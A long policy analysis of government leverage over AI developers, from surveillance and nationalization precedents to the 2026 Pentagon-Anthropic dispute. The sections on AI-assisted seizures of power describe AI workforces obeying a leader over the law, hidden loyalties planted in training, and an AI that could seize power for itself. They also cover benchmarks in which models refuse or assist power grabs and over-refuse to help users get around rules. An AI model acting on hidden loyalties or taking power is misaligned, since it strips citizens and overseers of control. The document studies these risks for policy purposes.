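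| Ant and Alibaba, from 2020 | Restructuring and new business practices | Blocked share sale and fines | Complied | Other technology companies | Fines eased; founder lost control of Ant |
| Golden shares, from 2017 | A say in company decisions | Regulation and small stakes | Accepted | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent units | Still in use in 2026 |

### What separated temporary control from lasting control

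In the American cases, independent courts usually sided with the government. Judges upheld the telephone takeover, ordered Yahoo to comply and approved the phone companies' immunity, though they struck down the steel seizure. Even courts that usually side with the government can limit the consequences a company faces for refusing. Yahoo lost its case but remained the same company under the same owners, whereas Khodorkovsky lost his company and his freedom.

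Congress had a larger effect, for better and worse. It returned the railroads and telephones to private control, but in 2008 it gave legal immunity to companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance. One reason may be that shippers and telephone customers could see the cost of federal control on their bills. Most people whose call records went to the NSA didn't notice, so fewer complained to their representatives. A hidden change to an AI model would probably draw as little protest.

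Secrecy also helps explain why some arrangements lasted so long. The Clipper plan failed after about three years and the Apple dispute ended within weeks, both in public view. The NSA collected phone records in bulk for about 14 years, and Congress stopped it only after a leak. Disclosure is still a problem with Section 702. By late October 2026, the administration had missed a September deadline to publish the March ruling in which the surveillance court reportedly criticized how agencies search for Americans' messages. Members of Congress were therefore debating renewal without a public account of its findings. But control can last without secrecy, since anyone can look up China's golden shares in a corporate database.

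An end date is useful mainly because opponents of a power can end it by blocking an extension, which is far easier than passing a law to repeal it. In June 2026, House members who opposed Section 702 voted down an extension, but the court's earlier approval allowed the surveillance to continue for up to nine more months. An end date therefore has to cover orders issued under a power as well as the power itself.

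Ownership may matter even more. The American government operated the railroads but never owned them, so their private owners kept a legal right to get them back. Gazprom and Rosneft, however, bought the assets they took over. A shareholding does not expire on its own, which is relevant to the debate over a government stake in OpenAI.

The number of firms had mixed effects. Because the NSA had several phone companies to choose from, Qwest's refusal left a gap in its coverage but did not stop the program. But Russia had so few independent television channels that the state could deal with them one at a time. Having many companies protects the public only if the government needs most of them, or if customers can move to one that has refused.

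Gusinsky and Durov protected themselves by leaving Russia, but they lost their companies. Unlike a railroad or an oil field, an AI developer could in principle move its staff and models abroad, but its home government could use export controls on model weights to stop it.

### Cause or symptom

These cases cannot show how often government pressure escalates, because they are famous for dramatic events such as a seizure, an arrest or a public refusal. Thousands of ordinary requests that companies quietly granted or officials dropped have left no comparable record. If those were included, escalation might look much rarer and quiet compliance much more common.

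Russia and China lacked both independent courts and an effective legislature, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which of these supposed safeguards mattered more. The American takeovers of 1917 and 1918 also had the advantage of taking place during a war that ended. Nobody could say when the campaign against terrorism was over, and this may be as good an explanation as secrecy for how long the surveillance programs lasted.

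Pressure on companies may also be a symptom of concentrated state power rather than a cause. In China, the Communist Party had controlled the courts and the legislature for seven decades before it stopped Ant's share sale. The crackdown showed how much power the party already had over business and probably added to it.

Russia offers better evidence for the opposite view. In 2000 it still had elected regional governors, a divided parliament and national television channels that criticized the president. The state took NTV first, and the other checks weakened over the next few years. Without a critical national channel, Putin's opponents found it harder to reach voters, so control of a company probably helped remove other limits on his power. But he could send armed police into Media-Most in his first week as president, so he could already use prosecutors and the security services. Rising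 oil revenue and the war in Chechnya also strengthened him, and he might have overcome the governors and parliament even if Gusinsky had kept his channel.

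## How control over AI developers could add to state power

Putin needed police, investigators and Gazprom's managers to take over NTV, and any of them could in principle have refused. The argument's last premise, that control over AI developers removes checks on state power, depends on AI doing this kind of work. A model's refusals would then matter much as a police officer's do now, and the developer's policy would determine what the model refuses.

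### Why human refusal has been a check

Suppose an illegal order takes 1,000 people to carry out, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and warning others. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone complies is about 1 in 23,000. If AI lets 20 people do the same job, the chance rises to about 82 percent.

Officials watch each other before deciding what to do. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, a work of legal scholarship, describes legal systems as systems of prediction, in which officials follow the rules because they expect other officials to. A few visible refusals can therefore change what other officials do. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

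Refusal can also fail to stop an order. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his army took part in the crackdown.

Copies of an AI model vary less than soldiers do because they come from the same training, so 10,000 copies given the same order will mostly respond alike. They could therefore refuse more reliably than people, as long as the developer wants them to refuse. But a government that controls the developer's policy only has to change one decision, whereas the Soviet plotters had to win over one unit after another.

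### Research on AI-assisted seizures of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, which could include a head of state, might use AI to take power. They argue that even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI could end this dependence by replacing these people.

The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A leader could staff the government and the military with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty that testing doesn't detect. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has only weaker models.

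Government pressure on a developer most directly affects the first of these dangers, obedience to a leader. If officials ordered a developer to remove a model's refusals from government work, the resulting system would do what its user asks, even if those officials were not considering a coup. Pressure can also create exclusive access, as it did for a few weeks in mid-2026 with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials had a plausible security reason then, but a government with worse intentions could delay public access for much longer.

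Research on people using AI to seek power is still largely theoretical, as Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *PowerBench*. Nobody has yet observed a government compel a developer to change a model and then use that model to escape oversight by its own courts or legislature.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also starts from the people who carry out orders. He writes that they often have limits to how inhumane they will be, which restrains today's autocrats, but that AI would have no such limits. He most fears autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks China as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with strong AI industries. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spy agencies on their own people, but leaders might get around them because "AI tools require so few people to operate."

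Amodei argues that even if rival countries could use AI to defend themselves against each other, each government could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. This assumes that the public's models stay far behind the state's, which was not true for part of 2026, when ordinary customers could use Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But the export order showed how quickly a government can take such a model away from them.

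Other critics question Amodei's motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its Pentagon contract. The Decoder adds that Anthropic works with Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants, so Anthropic's own products could strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei's commercial interests are a reason to check his claims, but they do not show that the mechanism he describes is wrong, and the criticism about Palantir relies on the same mechanism.

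*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a better objection, which is that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. A president with an obedient AI workforce could still lose an election or a court case. For the premise to hold, AI must therefore weaken the people who run elections and enforce judgments, not just make the executive more efficient.

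Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that such a person could not easily use humans to control the AI at the same time, which would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, exposing the public to the danger of a takeover by the AI as well as by the leader.

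### Analyzing data that the state can lawfully buy

American data brokers sell records of where phones have been and what their owners buy. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar records from brokers without a warrant.

Most of these records go unread because reading them takes too long. If an analyst needed an hour for each person's file, covering 250 million adults would take 125,000 analysts a full year. If a model could read a file for ten cents, the whole job would cost $25 million. These figures are invented, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance. It finds authoritarian uses of technology in democracies as well as autocracies.

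An agency could proceed in four steps:

1. It buys the records and merges them into one file per person.
2. A model reads each file and infers things the person never stated, such as political views or a plan to attend a protest.
3. The model ranks people by whatever the agency cares about.
4. Officials use the list to decide whom to question, audit or turn away.

Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Such recording would once have been fairly harmless because nobody could sort through so much speech, but a government could use AI to estimate the loyalty of most citizens from the recordings.

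Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans limits what the government can do with its model. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Ezra Klein says that the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down over this limit, specifically over commercially available data. If the government forced a change, Anthropic would only have to delete the ban. "All lawful uses" includes analyzing lawfully bought data, and the model would need little or no retraining because it already summarizes records for businesses every day. Training the model to refuse would not help much, since a model that sees one file at a time may have no way of knowing that there are 250 million more.

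The results would contain many mistakes. A model that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of adults would put 2.5 million people on the list. That would be a serious problem for an agency looking for a few terrorists, but officials who wanted to intimidate critics might not mind. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that a temporary advantage of this kind can become permanent authority if nothing forces the state to give it up after a crisis. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which lasted 14 years, is a precedent. But officials would still need people or machines to act on the list.

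### Replacing officials, police and soldiers

In 1972 President Nixon's aide John Dean gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. With the treasury secretary's support, Walters locked the list in a safe and did not act on it.

An AI system could take over government work gradually. A tax agency might start by having a model prepare audit files for its staff to review. As the model prepares more files, staff have less time to review each one. Eventually the agency can continue the audits without an employee who objects, whether or not it hires a replacement. Staff still sign the forms, but their refusal no longer works as a check on the agency.

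Office work like this may matter sooner than robot armies. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that the important disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about bureaucratic uses of AI, in wars abroad and perhaps against a state's own people. This seems right about the near future, because governments already coerce many people through tax files, permits and watch lists, and language models are good at paperwork. Replacing police and soldiers would also require machines that can use force, and people to build and repair them. Amodei concedes that the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war are not yet fully autonomous, but he fears that one person or a handful could eventually run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

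Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare restricts autonomous weapons but does not cover the use of AI in a tax office. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions comes closer to covering tax work. Otherwise, the main obstacle is what the model has learned to refuse. A government that wanted a fully obedient AI workforce would have to get the contract limits removed and the model retrained. Retraining is slower than removing the limits and harder to justify under the Defense Production Act.

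Current models would be an unreliable obstacle to a state seeking more power. Martorell and colleagues sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests for help with shifting power. Some requests would give the user power at nobody's expense, some would reduce another party's power, and the rest would let the user take power from someone else.

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| User gains power, nobody loses it | 3.1% |
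| Another party loses power, user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from another party | 23.6% |
| The same, when the target is one person | 13.8% |
| The same, when the target is a society | 41.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other requests. Their refusals of power grabs also rose with the size of the target, a pattern that did not appear in a control set of sensitive requests that shifted no power. Both results suggest that the models respond to something about power itself. But the models still gave at least some help with almost three in five attempts to take power from a whole society. Within power grabs, the researchers detected no difference in how the models treated dominant users and newcomers, whereas a good check on the state would be stricter with the powerful. The researchers tested single messages with the models' reasoning switched off, so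 a model in a government system, with other instructions and long tasks, could behave differently.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, built a similar test. *The Dictatorship Eval*, which he published in Free Systems, reports that some models refused openly authoritarian requests, but not reliably. He later wrote there that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8's results had improved. A developer can evidently strengthen these refusals if it chooses to, and could presumably weaken them if a government ordered it to.

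### Shaping what an assistant tells people

A government that wanted to influence what people read could ask a developer to change how its public assistant handles certain subjects. To comply, the developer would retrain the model or change the instructions that accompany every conversation. The assistant might then decline some questions, leave out facts or favor one side.

The change would spread beyond the developer's own app. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If these three companies made concessions, most of the products that other firms build on language models would be affected, and those firms might not know about the concessions.

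China openly makes such demands in its 2023 rules, which require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions of each request. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when the user wanted to organize other people, even in peaceful support of the government. This matches earlier research, which found that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but are much stricter about anything that could bring people together.

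Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, because a model may also learn it from censored training data. In their broader comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other sensitive ones, but with so few models this could easily have been chance.

American users may already encounter other governments' restrictions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how AI models respond to requests for criticism of authorities in five countries that punish such speech and five that do not. Its *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The researchers ran the tests from Australia, mostly on servers in the United States. The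 underlying study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), suggests that applications built on these models could be spreading the restrictions inadvertently. If a government can affect foreign models this way without asking, one with leverage over the developer could probably achieve more.

Such changes are hard to notice. Anyone can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who asked a question sees the refusal. The Oversight Board's comparison shows that outsiders can still detect a pattern by asking the same question about several countries. They would have more trouble detecting omissions by an assistant that answered every question.

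An AI model's refusals do not always protect people from the state. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) finds that models routinely decline to help users get around rules, including unjust rules and those of illegitimate authorities. These refusals help whoever writes the rules, so officials who wanted to make resistance harder might ask a developer for more of them, and could describe them as a safety measure.

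The developer policies that could hinder government use of AI for propaganda are general principles for the models. Under Anthropic's principles, Claude should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's are against eroding civic participation. Neither of Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon covers propaganda, although Amodei's essay treats mass propaganda, like domestic surveillance, as a bright red line. He expects that an assistant with years of information about someone could win that person over to almost any ideology. His evidence is that some users already form intense attachments to chatbots or develop delusions with them, but this falls far short of showing that AI could convert a population. Hiding information would require much less capable AI. In the United States, government pressure to hide information would also give the company its strongest First Amendment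 claim, but the company would have to be willing to sue.

### If the state can use another model

A usage policy may fail to stop officials even if the company keeps it. Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it might never have found out about a breach of the surveillance ban. In a declaration cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic would have learned something from such calls about how the military was using Claude, but only if officials chose to make them.

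A written ban still has some value, because a Pentagon lawyer or analyst who objects to an order can cite it. That value shrinks as AI takes over the work of the people who might object.

Officials can also go to another developer, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI on the day it expelled Anthropic. In tests by Martorell and colleagues, the strictest model refused 35.1 percent of the power-shifting requests and the most permissive refused 1.0 percent, so a user who could choose among the models would rarely have to accept a refusal. If every company declined, a government could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Anyone who has such a model can remove its safeguards, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends that developers test how well the safeguards resist removal before they release a model. A large state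 could also train its own model.

This objection is strongest for surveillance, because reading and sorting files does not require the best model on the market. A law would protect people better here than any company's policy, since it would apply to every model an agency might use, including the agency's own. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that such limits belong in a statute rather than in a defense contract. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson, who is much less sympathetic to Anthropic, also looks to Congress to set them by law. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get, but it died in the Senate.

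Ball adds that people who want a result soon no longer count on Congress to pass a law. A law against surveillance also depends on people revealing violations, as leakers did with the NSA's programs. If an AI model did most of the surveillance work, fewer people would know about violations.

A developer's refusal would matter more if its model could do something important that no other model could. Hyperdimensional notes that until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model available for classified work. The six-month phase-out suggests that switching takes time. Such a delay could ruin a coup, which has to succeed before courts, legislators and other officials can organize against it, but it would not stop a government that can wait.

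The government's interest in Mythos shows how attractive a lead in capability can be. Weeks after President Trump's ban, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model, and the White House budget office was drawing up procedures for other agencies to use it, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. There is no public evidence that Anthropic regained its two contract limits in return. OpenAI had a competing model, GPT-5.6, ready about two weeks after Mythos 5 came out.

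A refusal would last longer than that only if the other leading developers also refused or the refusing developer had a much larger lead. The model would also have to stay on the developer's servers, out of reach of officials who might retrain it. A company in that position would itself hold a worrying amount of power, and the government would have more reason to use the Defense Production Act against it.

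## Whether elected officials or companies should set the limits

A company that could stop the government by refusing its demands would itself be powerful, and its leaders are not elected. Many commentators who dislike what Hegseth did to Anthropic still agree with him that an AI company should not decide what the military may do.

### The case for elected officials

Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's position in February, shortly before the ultimatum. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports his argument that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations to implement them, and a company should not add its own policies. He wanted guardrails suited to military work, and he thought existing surveillance law and the department's rules on autonomous weapons were enough.

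Voters can replace a president, Congress can cut off a program's money, and judges can order an agency to stop, but voters have no comparable power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Rozenshtein, who called the Pentagon's threats disproportionate, still would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose which missions it flew. He also asks readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 whose AI supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's supporters would presumably want that administration to be free to drop xAI.

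The America First Policy Institute's version of the argument depends on how deeply a supplier is embedded in military systems. O'Neill argues that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to American defense and then claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology (*AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, 2026). Foretek (2026) reported that in November the institute urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

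Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks even simple-sounding limits give a company too much say. In a post that Stratechery quotes, he asks what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive, for example when a carrier group is off a hostile coast. Whoever answers such questions is making military policy. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has a business interest in good relations with it, but his point about definitions is good.

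### Private power as the rival danger

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith starts from the principle that a state must have a monopoly on force. For example, Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Smith argues that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, whoever runs the leading company could have more power than any government, and if several companies reached that point at the same time, their chief executives would be like warlords. Smith considers Amodei a friend and dislikes the administration's lawlessness, but he concludes that AI companies have to submit to the state.

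Ben Thompson, who makes a similar argument, concedes that current models do not rival the US military. The worry remains, because a government would be acting too late if it waited until a company was stronger than it was. Wiblin's better objection is that a government that feared private superweapons would write rules for the whole industry and probably take a bill to Congress, whereas this one punished a single company.

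The argument also gives little guidance on who within the state should have control. Moving control of the best models from a chief executive to a president with an obedient AI workforce would leave the power just as concentrated. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy, points out in *Big Tech's War on Democracy* (Compact) that Hegseth and Amodei both claimed to speak for American values. He suspects that Americans would prefer that no public or private body have sweeping control over their lives.

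### What a supplier may refuse

Rozenshtein responds to the F-35 problem that Anthropic does not have to sell to the military without conditions, and the Pentagon does not have to buy from Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute accepts much of this. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer wrote after Judge Lin's August ruling that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and that national security claims do not end judicial review. Thayer objects, however, to a supplier that stays inside military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations."

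The government had agreed to the limits and Anthropic could not enforce them, so "veto" is too strong a word. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome such limits because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

The F-35 comparison also works better for one of Anthropic's two limits than for the other. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models were too unreliable. That is much like an aircraft maker warning against flying its plane in a storm, and the manufacturer usually knows best. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. That is a political judgment, and a chief executive has no more authority to make it than any other citizen, though any citizen may decline to help with something he thinks is wrong.

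### How much "lawful" rules out

Michael's position depends on the law covering what AI can now do. Agencies already buy personal data without warrants, which is one large gap in the law. Congress has also set few limits on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that American policy on them relies largely on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than on statute.

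Michael told reporters that plenty of rules on autonomy already existed, but his own department wrote those rules and can rewrite them. On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein raised the same problem about OpenAI's contract. He said OpenAI may have believed in good faith that the Pentagon's guidelines protected it, while the Pentagon was content because it could change them. On weapons, "all lawful uses" therefore comes close to meaning any use that the Pentagon's own rules allow.

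### One official or a legislature

Michael invoked Congress, but Congress never voted on the clause. Hegseth, who holds no elected office, imposed it by memo. Congress had, however, passed a law on excluding risky suppliers. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power to deal with such suppliers but also prescribed when and how to use it. An official who skips those steps overrides elected legislators, just as a company might. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, but he also notes that Congress played no part in the affair, or even in the Pentagon's new name, which only Congress can make official.

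A reasonable reply is that no government could function if legislators had to approve every contract clause, that voters know presidents choose their own secretaries, and that Congress could have overruled Hegseth but did not. Amodei also wanted Congress to settle the matter. According to Compact, he said that it moves too slowly and that Anthropic could meanwhile judge where the technology was getting ahead of the law. The Pentagon could give the same excuse for acting on its own judgment. The two sides differed more in what they could impose while they waited. Anthropic's terms bound customers who had agreed to them, but Hegseth's February 27 announcement extended to other companies' private business.

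Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. This makes it hard to claim that the limits went against public opinion. But it does not show that people want companies to set them, since many respondents might be just as happy with limits set by law.

### Safety regulation and the charge of hypocrisy

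Some people support AI safety regulation but object when a government dictates terms to an AI company, which may seem inconsistent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who used to favor government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, replies that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers. Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy similarly treats regulation for public safety and the balance of power between state and society as separate problems, and he wants changes in both.

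The fire chief is an easy case because bribery is plainly corrupt, but critics of the Pentagon need a test that doesn't depend on whether they like the result. The usual test is whether the government issued a general rule or a case-by-case order. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer another in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think an intervention needs more justification the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal process of government.

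The table applies the distinction between rules and orders to four examples.

| Example | Covers every company in a class | What a company loses by refusing | Discretion officials keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring a license to release powerful models | Yes | The right to release its model | Little if the license depends on published tests, a lot if the standard is vague |
| An agency declining a contract | No | One customer | Wide, but only over its own purchases |
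| An order aimed at one firm | No | Possibly most of its business | Wide |
| Nationalization of all the leading developers | Yes | The company | Almost unlimited |

Declining a contract singles out one company, yet hardly anyone objects unless every agency stops buying at once, as Trump ordered in February.

The distinction is meant to catch orders aimed at one firm, but sometimes a regulator has to single out a company. If one bakery sells contaminated bread, the recall should cover only that bakery. Likewise, if only one model has a dangerous flaw, the order should cover only that model. Such an order is much safer if officials write the standard beforehand, show the company their evidence, and have to defend the decision on appeal. The June export order had no published standard.

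A licensing law formally applies to everyone, but an official still decides each application. American broadcasters have long needed licenses under a law that requires them to serve the public interest. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, describes how Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke licenses over coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's remarks about Trump. A license that depended on a published test, such as whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, would give officials less leverage.

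Nationalization is the clearest case where the distinction fails. A public law that took over every leading developer on equal terms would count as a general rule, but officials could then change any model by instructing their own staff, and no outside company could refuse or sue. The distinction is therefore a useful first check, but it has to apply to the decisions officials make after a law takes effect as well as to the law itself. By that standard, a declined contract and a narrowly written license are acceptable, and nationalization is acceptable only if something else replaces the companies' ability to refuse.

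### The case against even general controls

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, accepts that some regulation is necessary but says he does not know how to design a system that officials could not use to take control. He notes that officials used one law that does not mention AI against Anthropic and threatened to use another. He expects them to do far more with a law written for AI.

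Both laws were useful to Hegseth partly because they were worded so broadly. A new law could be narrower and forbid the kind of pressure he used, but Congress might not write it that way. Patel's worry is reasonable for a law that gives one agency open-ended authority to decide which models are safe.

To support his objection, Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would end the airlines' entrenched influence over it, and he worked with Congress to do so. Thierer expects AI licensing to likewise leave a few protected companies competing for officials' favor. *The Trump-Sanders plan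 to nationalize AI*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls AI "aligned with political power" a greater danger than AI that is misaligned with humanity.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less hostile to regulation but think licensing would lead to broader restrictions. Competitors catch up within months, so a government trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would next have to restrict downloadable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The two would rather spend money on defenses that work no matter who has the model, such as finding flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. They admit that this requires many agencies and a competent Congress, which makes a quick executive order tempting.

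The airline board and the broadcasting threats are good evidence that broad licensing powers invite abuse, but weaker evidence against rules in general. Thierer himself prefers "generally applicable regulations" to government ownership. The lack of an AI licensing law did not protect Anthropic in 2026. Officials turned to older powers, which had fewer safeguards than a modern licensing law might have had.

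Leaving the limits to companies has its own risks. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), defends Anthropic's right to set terms but doubts that usage policies can restrain a government. He notes that Anthropic had recently backed away from earlier commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. A company can drop a limit whenever it comes under competitive pressure, but repealing a statute takes another vote of Congress.

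### The debate over nationalization

Supporters of public ownership think regulation alone leaves too much power with the companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI developers, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions that hurt the public. Fortune (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass and reported that Sam Altman told Sanders he supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50 percent stake.

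The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Altman said in March that it might be better if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most things). However, Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him as saying this is unlikely on the current path.

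The senator's plan depends on whoever votes the government's shares acting for the public. An administration with half the board seats at Anthropic in February could have pressed for "all lawful uses" much more quietly than with an ultimatum. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The workers there may have been grateful, but an official with similar rights in an AI company could use them to influence its models' outputs.

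Ownership could also make the government too friendly to the companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agree with Bernie Sanders that private concentration is AI's most urgent risk, but they expect a government with a large stake to loosen regulations and suppress competition to protect its investment. They argue that Norway's reliance on its oil companies has held back its climate policy. The US government already has a large investment to protect in Intel. Its $10 billion stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026, according to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, and Trump had told Fortune that he should have asked for more.

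Control can be divided between government and companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually proceeds by degrees, through shareholdings, subsidies, procurement and export controls, and that by this definition it has already begun. He worries most about a government being shareholder, customer and regulator of the same company at once. He would put any public stake in a separate fund with limited voting rights, which would share the profits without giving officials much control. That fund would be nearly useless to someone who, like the senator, wants the shares in order to steer the companies.

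Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer a public option, in which governments build their own models and private developers have to match them to win customers. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. By August they had gone further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), which proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under congressional oversight if investors abandon them.

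They expect Congress to supervise those laboratories more closely than venture capitalists supervise the companies now. That is optimistic, because Congress did little about the Pentagon dispute. A public option carries less risk because private developers would remain, so users who distrusted the government's model could choose another. But Apertus does not perform nearly as well as the leading American models, and a public model that far behind would put little pressure on their developers.

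## Safeguards against escalation

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the laws its members proposed in response to the Pentagon dispute. Most of the surviving proposals depended on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 to 206, MeriTalk reported. The Senate had not voted on its version by mid-November. At that time, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no floor action before December and reported that a senior Democrat doubted President Trump would sign a compromise.

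Any measure left out of that bill will have to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

### Narrower grounds for excluding a supplier

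On March 4, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to forbid agencies from blacklisting a company that refuses to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Liccardo accepted that the government may ignore a company's advice or buy from someone else. He objected that officials were punishing Anthropic for asking for limits (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026).

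French Hill, the committee's Republican chairman, worried about undercutting government authority. He said that defense procurement will always involve uses someone objects to, and that this does not make the government retaliatory. His argument would be a good one against forcing the Pentagon to keep a supplier, which Liccardo had not asked for. The next day, a group of leaders from national security, business and technology wrote to the armed services committees that using section 3252 against an American company was "a profound departure from its intended purpose" (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026).

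Representative George Whitesides, another California Democrat, later wrote a more detailed amendment to that section. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) grouped it with more than 40 others for its June session on the defense bill. Before excluding an American supplier, the Pentagon would have to:

1. tell the company that it is considering exclusion, and share its reasons as far as national security allows;
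2. give the company 30 days to reply;
3. write down its evidence, the alternatives it considered and why they were not reasonably available;
4. assure Congress that it is not acting for a forbidden reason.

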